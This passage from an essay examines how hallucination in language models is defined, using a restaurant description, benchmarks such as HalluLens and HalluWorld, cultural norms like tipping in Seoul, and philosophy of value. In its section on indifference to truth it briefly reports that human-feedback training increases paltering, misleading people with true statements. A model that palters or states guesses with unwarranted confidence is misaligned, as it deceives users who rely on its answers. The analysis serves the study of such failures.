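Reports of other people's opinions are different because a reader can look them up. One LongWiki question asks about the reception of *Comedian*, the artwork consisting of a banana taped to a wall, including the opinions of various writers and artists. The filter should remove "the work is a joke" but keep "a critic called the work a joke", which is true or false depending on what the critic wrote. Attributing a judgement to a critic can therefore bring it into the score, where it counts as an error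 if the critic never made it.

### The training data as the reference

Bang and colleagues test whether an output agrees with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the user's input. They don't regard this as a test of factuality, which they say requires an "oracle", an authority outside the model that determines what is true. They note that such an authority can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They keep Ji and colleagues' terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but redefine an extrinsic hallucination as an output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

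Their examples concern the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 this is false, since Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so it is a hallucination.

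The practical argument for this separation is that the two faults have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less but won't know any more. Newer documents can correct an outdated answer, but such an answer is not a hallucination in this sense. On PreciseWikiQA, for example, Llama 3.1 405B refused 57 percent of the questions and got 27 percent of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4 percent and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. GPT-4o still gave more correct answers overall, 53 percent against 32 percent.

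Bang and colleagues judge hallucination against the training data, so they do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if any part of that data supports it. If the data contains a thousand reviews that call a café charming and one that calls it dreary, a model can repeat either opinion without hallucinating. The same applies to a prejudice that many websites in the data repeat. If two models trained on different texts make the same remark, one may be hallucinating and the other not.

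It is unclear what would count as supporting evidence for an opinion. Another text expressing the same opinion shows that someone holds it, which would support "some diners find the café charming" better than "the café is charming". Bang and colleagues don't draw this distinction, and they hardly need to for claims about dates and names.

A mathematical line of work goes further and defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) builds on a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that has some chance of appearing in the documents from which the training text is drawn. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it counts every opinion and mistake in the documents as a fact.

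Li and colleagues also use the training data, but as a requirement in addition to truth. They call an answer a procedural hallucination if all its statements are true but nothing in the training data supports them, reasoning that the model was right by luck. A model that praises a restaurant that its training data never mentions seems to be in a similar position, except that there is no agreed truth for its praise to match.

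Under the definition in HalluLens, a model that repeats a common opinion is not hallucinating, but the LongWiki score does not apply this rule to opinions. Nobody can easily search all the text behind a commercial model, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Wikipedia's editors try to report opinions without endorsing them, and praise for cafés is more likely to be on review sites. Even if Wikipedia did contain such praise, the extraction step would already have removed the corresponding claim from the model's answer.

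### Errors stated with confidence

Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for confident errors because a false statement does more harm when it includes no warning to the reader. They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "It opened in 1987" is confident in this sense, and "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1987" is not. The definition depends only on the wording, not on the probability the model assigned to the date internally.

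They then divide wrong answers by asking the same question in other ways. The variants may change the phrasing, the instructions or the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, but they must not add hints. Let $r(c)$ be the response under condition $c$, where $c_0$ is the original prompt. If $r(c_0)$ is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

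- semantic illusion, if $r(c)$ is correct for at least one $c$;
- expressed uncertainty, if no $r(c)$ is correct but at least one admits to being unsure;
- confabulation, if every $r(c)$ is wrong and none admits to being unsure.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. The name "semantic illusion" comes from a psychological experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. In a semantic illusion, a model likewise has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. In a confabulation, the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot access it.

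Kim and colleagues tried this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, though about ten were enough for stable labels. When the prompt did not invite the models to admit ignorance, 62 percent of the wrongly answered questions were labelled semantic illusions, 36 percent confabulations and 2 percent expressed uncertainty. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 percent, but confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent.

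That shift is good news for anyone who writes instructions for chatbots, but it also exposes a flaw in the labels. In most of those cases, the model answered the original prompt wrongly and without any sign of doubt, yet the question no longer counts as a hallucination because a reworded prompt produced "I don't know". Conversely, a model that answers "I don't know" to the original prompt gets the label semantic illusion, and so counts as hallucinating, if one paraphrase produces the right answer. The labels describe what a model can do with a question, which is useful for repairing the model, but they don't always match the definition of a confident error in the response the user received.

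Luck is another possible objection, because one correct response is enough to make a semantic illusion, but it can't explain most of the results. The full set of conditions without the invitation has 450 combinations (30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings), so a model that picked birthdays uniformly at random would have about a 71 percent chance of getting the right one at least once. For the typical semantic illusion, however, between one in eight and one in six paraphrases produced the correct answer, far more often than random guessing at a date would. Luck is a more serious worry for yes-or-no questions.

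Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20 percent of confabulations. The uncertainty-based detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to responses that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations. When the models were allowed to answer "I don't know", these detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations on average, though this varied widely between methods.

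Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found a similar weakness with different labels. They compared 46 measures of model uncertainty, using three older models and four tasks, three of them from HalluLens. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. These two studies suggest that developers can't safely rely on low uncertainty instead of checking the answer.

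### Definitions that need a right answer

Each of Kim and colleagues' labels depends on whether a response is correct, which they determine by comparing it with a known answer. "Is the atmosphere amazing?" has no such answer, so none of the labels applies. Even the expressed uncertainty label requires that no response be correct. Part of the procedure still works, since one can ask about the atmosphere in ten ways and see whether the model's verdict changes. This would be a useful measure of how stable the model's opinion is, but a model can consistently give an unreasonable opinion.

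Kalai and colleagues have the same dependence in their mathematics. They derive the rate of errors after pretraining from an easier task, which is to tell valid responses from erroneous ones. To use a language model for this task, they count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of cases that this procedure gets wrong, on an even mixture of valid responses and random errors, then the model's own error rate satisfies

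$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the valid and erroneous responses to prompt $c$, and $\delta$ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. This difference is usually small after pretraining. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is only about 0.005. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often state wrong ones.

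If every verdict on an atmosphere counts as valid, $\mathcal{E}_c$ is empty, so the fraction's denominator is zero and the bound gives no information. Classifying "amazing" as valid and "dreary" as an error would restore the bound. The theorem would then limit how closely a model can match that classification, whether or not the classification is sensible.

Their remedy for guessing has the same limit. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, giving one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

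$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake costs nine points. Compare this with Kim and colleagues' definition in the case of a model that is 95 percent sure, answers without a hedge and turns out to be wrong. It has hallucinated by their definition, although it followed the instruction perfectly. For a question of taste, $p$ has no meaning until someone says what being right would be. One could replace it with the probability that a particular diner would agree, but that is a forecast about the diner, and the facts can prove it wrong.

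Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete. They also point out that the prompt and response may not contain enough information to judge whether the response is wrong. For example, a user who asks about phones may mean landlines but get an answer about mobiles. Questions about manners often have this problem, because the right answer depends on a place or occasion the user didn't mention.

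### Indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues offer an account that doesn't require checking a model's output against correct answers. They borrow it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A student who pads an essay on a book he hasn't read may write some true sentences without caring whether they are true. According to Hicks and colleagues, a language model always produces text this way, because its developers designed it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world.

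They also refuse to call a chatbot's false statements lies, because a lie requires a speaker who believes a statement to be false and wants the hearer to believe it. In their view, nothing unusual happens when a model "hallucinates" a falsehood, since the same process produces its true statements. They argue that connecting the model to a database doesn't change this, because the retrieved text is only more material for producing convincing words. They call the result soft bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. More tentatively, they suggest it may be hard bullshit, which does require such an intention, if one is willing to attribute intentions to the model or find them in its design.

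This argument is weakest where it infers how a model must behave from how it works. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that with suitable guardrails they need not, and that whether a model bullshits depends on its particular make-up, as it does with people. Developers now often train models specifically to make fewer false statements. The models' internal states also carry some information about error. Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a Llama 2 model, and it was right about 72 percent of the time about whether the model was continuing a Wikipedia passage with the correct name. A developer could use such signals to make a model's output depend more on the truth, though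 they don't show that the model cares about the truth.

Training can also make a model more indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a Bullshit Index to measure this indifference and reports that it increases with training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of responses guide the model. Such training particularly increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If indifference can rise and fall with training, it should be measured in each model rather than assumed of all language models.

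*Chatbot apologies* (2025) raises a difficulty for applying Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to matters of taste, even though that notion needs no answer key. Nobody expects an apology to be true in the way an assertion is, so it makes no sense to condemn a chatbot for being indifferent to the truth of its apology. Frankfurt's notion would have to be broader, for example covering apologies made without regard for who did what to whom. Praise seems to need a similar extension. A model that calls a venue's atmosphere amazing may have no truth to be indifferent to, but it can still offer that praise without regard to whether anyone has enjoyed an evening there.

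Extended this way, the charge applies to opinions, but it can't be used to rank them because it concerns how the model arrived at a statement, not what the statement says. For example, a compliment may be deserved even if the model produced it carelessly.

### The six sentences without the data sheet

Suppose a user asks about the restaurant in Seoul without supplying a data sheet, and the model returns the same six sentences. The restaurant does serve Italian food, and at least one diner dislikes it. The table gives the results for the factual definition, for confident error, and for the definition that uses the training data.

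| Sentence | Factual error? | Confident error? | At odds with the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Italian food | no | no | no, if some text says so |
| (b) opened in 1987 | yes | yes | yes, unless some text gives that year |
| (c) amazing atmosphere | no verdict | no verdict | no, if a reviewer said so |
| (d) diners should tip | yes | yes | depends on whether texts about other countries count |
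| (e) wrong to order the veal | no verdict | no verdict | no, if texts that condemn eating veal count |
| (f) everyone agrees it is the best | yes | yes | yes, unless some text says so |

The factual and confident definitions agree throughout because the model doesn't hedge. If (b) read "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1987", the date would still be wrong, but the sentence would no longer be a hallucination by Kim and colleagues' definition.

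The score for the whole description depends heavily on the filter. Leaving out (c) and (e) gives one true claim out of four, or 25 percent. Counting them as unsupported gives one out of six, or 17 percent. But a model that extracts claims could easily take (d) for advice, which *VERISCORE* excludes, and (f) for an opinion, because it contains the word "best". Only (a) and (b) would then remain, and the score would rise to 50 percent because two errors had been left out. Whether the model takes (d) for advice depends partly on how it is worded. "Diners are expected to tip" reads as a report of a custom, while "Remember to tip your waiter" is plainly advice, but a visitor who followed either would make the same mistake.

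Rephrasing the question works well as a test for (b). If the model gives 1994 under any of ten phrasings, the error is a semantic illusion. If the model never gives 1994 and never admits doubt, the error is a confabulation. The test is much weaker for (d), because "Do diners in Seoul customarily tip?" has only two answers. A model that guessed at random would have a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and its lucky guess would be mistaken for knowledge it had failed to use. For (e) there is no answer to recover, but the same ten phrasings could still reveal that the model condemns the veal when the user sounds disapproving and recommends it when the user sounds hungry.

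## A general definition that names its standard of truth

The definitions so far disagree mainly about what to check an output against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) let this reference vary, but require it to be stated before anything is called a hallucination. Their definition is close to the source-based one when the reference is the user's document, and is the same as the factual one when the reference is the facts of the world.

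The address of Sherlock Holmes shows why a definition has to state its reference. In Conan Doyle's stories he lives at 221B Baker Street, but no such person ever lived in London. A chatbot that gives this address is right if the reference is the stories and wrong if it is a record of people who have lived in London. Most users who ask about Holmes mean the stories, but a definition that mentions only "the facts" doesn't allow for this.

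### The parts of the definition

The reference is what Liu and colleagues call a reference world model, which they write as

$$W = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{R}).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is a set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of rules that limit which states can go with which histories. In chess, one of their examples, a state is a position on the board, a history is the sequence of moves that led to it, and the rules are those of the game. For an input $x$, the definition needs three more parts:

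- a view $V(W,x)$, the relevant part of the world that the model can see;
- a conflict policy $P$, which settles which source wins when sources disagree;
- a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which labels each atomic claim $c$ true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of atomic claims in an output $y$, then $y$ hallucinates with respect to $W$ and $P$ if and only if

$$\exists c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

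Under this definition, a text with even one false claim counts as a hallucination, so a long biography with a single wrong date gets the same label as one that is invented throughout, although their precision scores would differ.

In one worked example, a model summarises a news article reporting that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was 2.1 billion dollars, below the 2.3 billion that analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply chain disruptions. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of 2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The article is the reference, the model is given all of it, and the conflict policy does not let outside knowledge override it. The revenue figure is true but the other two claims are false, so the summary contains hallucinations.

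The verdict on the praise depends on an assumption in the rules for this task, that the article is a complete description of the events. An executive can blame suppliers for a shortfall and still praise the company, so the article doesn't strictly contradict the praise. But if the article is complete and mentions no praise, there was none.

The view does not appear in the final condition, but it helps to explain an error. In another task, a model without documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won the prize, so the claim is false even though the model had no access to the Nobel records. A model that was given the records and still named Murakami would get the same label, but giving it a search engine would not help.

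The conflict policy determines which answers count as true when sources disagree. For example, if a document says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars, the answer "Paris" is false under a policy that puts the document above everything else, but true under one that puts the facts above the document.

### When the reference is silent

Liu and colleagues use the value "unknown" in a task about Freedonia, a country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model has a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but it answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. The claim about the capital is false, and the claim about the population is unknown because nothing in the reference bears on it. Since only false claims count as hallucinations, an answer that gave only the invented population would not be one.

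Opinions get the same treatment. A reference made up of facts that someone could look up doesn't cover whether a restaurant's atmosphere is amazing or dreary, so either claim is unknown and does not count as a hallucination.

Some opinions never reach the truth function because claim extraction leaves them out. The answer about the Nobel Prize credits Murakami's "masterful novels", but the claims that Liu and colleagues extract from it omit "masterful" and mention only the prize and the novels' themes. The fact-checking methods described earlier filter out opinions in a similar way.

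The value "unknown" also makes the definition narrower than some of those it is meant to unify. An unsupported addition to a summary, which Ji and colleagues call an extrinsic hallucination, is unknown under this definition, so it doesn't count as a hallucination unless the evaluator assumes that the source is complete, as in the TechCorp task. That assumption may be reasonable for a short news item, but it would be absurd for the Seoul data sheet, which lists only food and prices. If the sheet were treated as complete, the claim about an amazing atmosphere would be false, but so would a claim that the restaurant has a kitchen.

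*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by many of the same researchers, treats unsupported answers more strictly. It tests models in simulated grids, chess games and recorded computer sessions, where a program tracks the full state of the world. For some questions, the correct answer is "cannot determine" because the model has too little information, and a definite answer counts as a hallucination. GPT-5.5 gave definite answers to 23 percent of such questions about computer sessions.

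A definite answer might still match the hidden state by luck, so it would not always be false under the original formula. One way to reconcile the two is to read a definite answer as also claiming that the evidence settles the question. Praise for the atmosphere written from a data sheet about food and prices then contains a false claim about the evidence. Reiter's rule gave a similar result.

"Unknown" can also cover different situations, as a similar label did in *NormAd* (2024). This benchmark gives models stories about etiquette in 75 countries and asks whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that "neither" could mean that the behaviour is borderline or that the rule behind the question doesn't apply. The second meaning is the intended one, because the "neither" cases pair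 a story with a rule from another culture, but the prompt doesn't explain this.

The seven models that Singh and colleagues tested recognised an average of 47 percent of these stories when the prompt included the rule, and only 5 percent when it just named a country. Adding a one-clause definition of "neither" raised the 47 percent figure by 33 percentage points, but accuracy on the other stories fell by 13 points.

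Evaluators who use the truth function could avoid this confusion by recording why a claim is unknown. The opening year is unknown relative to the data sheet because the sheet leaves it out, and a better reference would settle the question. Whether the atmosphere is amazing would remain unknown even with a longer data sheet. Advice to tip may be unknown because the user hasn't said which country it is for.

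### Customs as the reference

The reference can also be a community's customs. According to the CIA's *South Korea Travel Facts* (2024), restaurant staff in South Korea do not expect tips, so "Diners are expected to tip" is false relative to the customs of Seoul, though it is true relative to those of New York. *MUCAR* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, uses such a difference in one item. The model must predict how a customer will react to the words "Please tip me", and the right answer depends on the picture. A customer pictured in New York is used to such requests.

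Evaluators already use references of this kind. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) includes a question about which statements on Chinese etiquette are true, and it treats as false the statement that tipping is a common way to acknowledge good service. The reference is the Cultural Atlas, which is also the source of the rules in *NormAd*. Australian organisations produce the Atlas to inform the Australian public about other cultures, so models are judged against a guide written for outsiders. If the guide is wrong about a custom, the benchmark will penalise a correct answer.

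Customs also change, so the reference needs a date. DW's *Why South Koreans reject tipping for service* (2023) describes a nationwide debate over a tip jar in a Seoul bagel shop. Most people opposed making tips the norm. A tip box at another Seoul restaurant later caused a similar dispute, and asiae.co.kr's *"Did You Enjoy Your Meal?" Leaves Customers Uncomfortable* reports that some cafes and restaurants have begun to introduce tipping. Sentence (d) is still false, but someone checking it in ten years will need a guide newer than 2024.

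Customs are harder to write down when people follow them without being able to state them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives tipping as an example. People who live with the custom can tell whether a particular tip is appropriate, but they would struggle to state a rule that covers the kind of restaurant, the service and the location. A list of rules in $\mathcal{R}$ would therefore probably be incomplete. An evaluator could instead use local diners' judgements as the truth function.

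There is little doubt that Seoul's customs apply to the sentence about the restaurant there. The sentence means "Diners in Seoul are expected to tip", which is false wherever the person judging it lives. The choice of community matters when no place is given, for example when someone asks a chatbot only "Should I tip the waiter?"

### When several references are admissible

Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to one reference at a time. The rules below extend their definition to prompts that leave several references open, and they are not part of the original proposal. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of references that a reasonable person might apply to input $x$. One could call a claim $c$ a hallucination if it is false

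- under all of them, so that $T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$ for every $W \in \mathcal{A}(x)$;
- under some of them, so that this holds for at least one $W$;
- under the expected one, so that it holds for $W_u$, the reference that the user has in mind.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers depend on an unstated place, such as a question in Spanish asking for the national emergency number. The answer "911" is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, which uses 112. If both countries are admissible references, "911" counts as a hallucination when an answer has to be false under at least one reference, but not when it has to be false under all of them. If only the expected reference counts, whether "911" is a hallucination depends on where the user is.

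Requiring a claim to be false everywhere seems too lenient, since it would allow a model to give "911" as the emergency number to someone in Madrid. It also misses answers whose claims are each true somewhere but not all true in any one country. For example, an answer that gives 911 as the emergency number and the euro as the currency is wrong for both Mexico and Spain, even though the number is right for Mexico and the currency is right for Spain. An evaluator would have to check the whole answer against each country in turn to catch this error.

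A rule that counts a claim as a hallucination if it is false anywhere is strict, but a model can satisfy it by stating the scope of its answer. For example, "In Mexico the emergency number is 911" is true under every reference. *WildSEEK* (2026), an information-seeking benchmark, has a similar grading rule. If the user hasn't indicated a country, an answer loses credit for presenting American law or institutions as the default, unless it prominently says the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

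The expected reference is closest to what the user needs, but models often guess it wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages. In languages other than English, the American answer was also correct locally about 26 percent of the time, but the models included it in 50 percent of their responses. They often added the American answer to the correct local one, but in 6.5 percent of responses they gave it instead of the local one.

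A chatbot also can't reliably infer from the user's language which country's rules apply. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about topics such as taxes and unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts. An immigrant in Germany who writes in Chinese would often get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or state the scope of its answer.

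This evidence supports using the expected reference when the user has indicated a place, and otherwise counting an unqualified claim as a hallucination if it is false under any plausible reference. This would give developers a reason to have models ask about the scope or state it. It would also ease the burden on users outside English-speaking countries, who, according to *The Culture Within* (2026), currently have to supply context that others can leave out.

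Universal norms need no such qualification, but someone has to decide which norms are universal. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,323 norms into universal ones, such as the prohibition of torture, and culture-specific ones. They took the universal norms from human rights documents, ethics datasets and similar sources, and had people with first-hand knowledge of a culture check its specific norms. They name three errors: treating a specific norm as universal, treating a universal norm as specific, and assigning a norm to the wrong community.

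The models were asked to judge statements containing these errors. One refused the task, and the others accepted the error or gave further incorrect guidance in 29 to 51 percent of cases. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and graded the responses.

The labels can also be too narrow. *ScopeBench* presents the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but Japanese diners observe it too. In one of the tasks, a model makes an error if it ties a specific norm to any country other than its listed source. If Japan were among the candidates, a model that correctly tied the chopstick rule to Japan would be marked wrong.

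Tastes fit these rules less well than customs do. Suppose the admissible references are the opinions of different groups, such as groups of diners. If conflicting with one group's opinion were enough to make a statement a hallucination, nearly every opinion would be one. If a statement had to conflict with every group's opinion, only opinions that no group shares would count. The second rule might cover the study guide that calls the ending of *King Lear* cheerful, but it would not cover a prejudice that any of the groups shares, unless someone excluded that group.

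### Objections and limits

Liu and colleagues justify adding another definition by arguing that the field already has too many, each with a hidden assumption about the source of truth, and that theirs makes those assumptions explicit. They don't claim to be the first to describe hallucination as a mismatch with reality. They keep the word "hallucination", despite calls to replace it, because they consider it too entrenched.

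They also don't call every failure a hallucination. An agent that correctly identifies what is on a web page but picks a poor action has made a planning error. If it claims to have clicked a button that does not exist, it has hallucinated. They treat errors caused by training incentives as a separate category, in which a model may have low confidence in an answer but state it confidently because its training rewarded confident answers.

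The exception for incentives fits poorly with the formula. A model that guesses Adam Kalai's birthday because blank answers score nothing has made a false claim, and under the formula every false claim is a hallucination, whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formula is the better guide because an evaluator can compare the text with a reference but usually can't tell what the model knew.

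They acknowledge that splitting an output into claims involves choices and that a conflict policy can be subjective. Both limits matter a good deal for subjective statements. From "It is wrong to order the veal", an evaluator could extract a moral claim, the claim that the restaurant serves veal, or both. If the menu has no veal, an evaluator who extracts the claim about the menu will find a hallucination, but one who extracts only the moral claim will not. A conflict policy would be needed if the owner had written on the data sheet that diners should tip. Someone would have to decide whether the owner's wishes or Korean custom takes priority, because neither the sheet nor the custom settles that.

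### Who decides what goes into the reference

For the six sentences about the restaurant, the truth function gives the following values under three references. The last one includes local customs.

| Sentence | Data sheet | Data sheet, assumed complete | Facts about Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Italian food | true | true | true |
| (b) opened in 1987 | unknown | false | false |
| (c) amazing atmosphere | unknown | false | unknown |
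| (d) diners should tip | unknown | false | false |
| (e) wrong to order the veal | unknown | false | unknown |
| (f) everyone agrees it is the best | unknown | false | false |

If the reference is the plain data sheet, the description contains no hallucination, although five of its six sentences are extrinsic hallucinations by Ji and colleagues' definition. If the reference is the facts about Seoul, it contains hallucination because of what it says about the opening year, tipping and unanimous praise. The statements about the atmosphere and the veal don't affect the result either way.

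An evaluator could change that by adding entries for them. If the reference includes the code of a vegetarian society, (e) is true, and if it includes the tastes of a diner who found the place dreary, (c) is false and therefore a hallucination. The formula allows such references, even though Liu and colleagues describe the reference as capturing what is "objectively true in a given context". They also list clinical guidelines as a possible reference, and these include recommendations about what doctors should do. The formula does not depend on philosophical relativism, the view that such judgements are true only relative to a community, because it only records what follows once someone has chosen a reference.

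The definition therefore leaves the treatment of subjective errors to whoever specifies $W$. This works for customs, because people can check a proposed reference against what a community does. In the veal example, choosing a reference amounts to taking a side. Two evaluators who disagree about (e) can see that one used a vegetarian society's code and the other a butcher's, but the definition gives them no way to decide which to use.

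## Whether a statement of taste or value can be false

Fact-checking methods usually discard statements like (c), which praises the restaurant's atmosphere, and (e), which condemns ordering the veal. One could defend this with a short argument:

1. A hallucination has false or unsupported content.
2. Statements of taste and value are neither true nor false.
3. Therefore, statements of taste and value cannot be hallucinations.

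The argument is invalid because a statement that is neither true nor false might still be unsupported. Dziri and colleagues counted opinions as hallucinations for that reason. One could repair the argument by dropping "or unsupported" from the first premise, as Liu and colleagues in effect do, or by adding that only a statement that could be true can have or lack support. That addition has some appeal, since nobody would call "Enjoy your meal!" a hallucination even though the data sheet doesn't support it. But a reader can reasonably ask why the atmosphere is amazing and expect to hear about the lighting or the music. A writer who has no answer has done something wrong, even if the second premise is true.

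Philosophers have argued over the second premise for much longer than anyone has used language models, and most of their theories conflict with it.

### Opinions as expressions of feeling

The best known defence of the premise is A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds no fact but shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" therefore states nothing, and Ayer compares it to writing "Stealing money!!" He treats words like "beautiful" and "hideous" in the same way.

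On this view, called expressivism, (c) is a kind of cheer and (e) is a kind of boo. Ayer argues that such sentences don't even report the speaker's feelings, since a report would be false if the speaker lacked the feeling. If nobody has ever enjoyed an evening at the restaurant, the cheer in (c) is hollow but not false.

However, people talk about opinions as if they can be true or false. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, imagines John and Mary on a roller coaster. If John says "This is fun!", Mary can answer "That's not true!" The same answer would be bizarre if John had shouted "Whee!" People also reason with opinions. From "If this roller coaster has a loop, it is fun" and "This roller coaster has a loop", it follows that the roller coaster is fun. It is hard to explain why this inference is valid if its conclusion can't be true.

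Ayer also has to deny that people ever really dispute questions of value. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they express different feelings but don't contradict each other. He accepts this and argues that apparent disputes about value are about facts, such as a person's motives or the effects of an action. When people agree on the facts and still disagree, he says, they resort to abuse.

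Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, try to reconstruct a logic for value judgements in which "It is wrong to order the veal" conflicts with its denial. Kölbel (2004) points out in *Faultless Disagreement* that they will then presumably accept that it is a mistake to judge that ordering the veal is wrong if it isn't. That is close to saying that the judgement can be false, so even an expressivist may not want to rely on the second premise.

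### Moral claims as false, or as sometimes true

J. L. Mackie agreed with Ayer that there are no objective values but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about moral language. In 1977 he argued that people who make affirmative moral judgements talk as if they were describing moral properties, and that these judgements are in error because no such properties exist (Kalf 2018, *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*). This view is called error theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Error-theory and fictionalism* summarises it as the view that moral claims can be true or false but are "systematically and uniformly false".

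If error theory is correct, (e) is false and therefore a hallucination under the factual definition, but so is "It is wrong to poison the customers". An evaluator who adopted the theory would have to mark every affirmative moral claim as an error, including claims that nobody would want a model to stop making. "It is not wrong to order the veal" would be true, but only because nothing is wrong. The theory applies to (c) only if "amazing" is meant to describe an objective value, which is doubtful in a restaurant description.

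Some scholars doubt that Mackie held such a sweeping view. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, reads him as wanting to discard the moral claims that involve the error and keep the rest, some of which are true. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* goes further and argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind. On Ridge's reading, an evaluator would need to know which sort of claim (e) is before marking it false.

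Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. Mackie objected that moral properties would be unlike anything else in the world, and that moral codes vary between societies. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics*, takes these objections as a reason to study the resources of ethical thinking more closely, not to give up on objectivity. If a realist is right about the veal, (e) is simply true or false, in the same way as the opening year in (b).

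If realism is correct, a moral statement is true or false, but it is hard to find out which. Moral facts can't be looked up as a company's details can in a business register, and two careful people may reach opposite conclusions. According to *Faultless Moral Disagreement*, realism can allow for faultless disagreement if "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs and not whether the beliefs are true. Two annotators could then disagree about (e) without either being careless, although one of them would be wrong. Realism therefore undermines the second premise but gives an evaluator no way to score the sentence.

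### Truth that depends on a taste

Realism is less appealing for taste. MacFarlane (2006) observes in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if deliciousness were an objective property, most people would be bad at detecting it, because they disagree so much. Yet people call foods delicious without the caution that colour-blind people show about red and green.

Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a proposition $p$, another believes not-$p$, and neither has made a mistake. His example is a dispute about whether Matisse is better than Picasso, between two people who know both painters' work well. There is a simple argument that no such disagreement is possible. Either $p$ or not-$p$ is the case, so one of the two people believes something untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake.

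One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the two people really disagree. According to contextualism, "The atmosphere is amazing" means something like "I enjoy the atmosphere", so one diner can say it and another can deny it without contradiction. Oddly, this would make (c) false when a model writes it from a data sheet, even if every diner loved the place, because the model has never spent an evening there.

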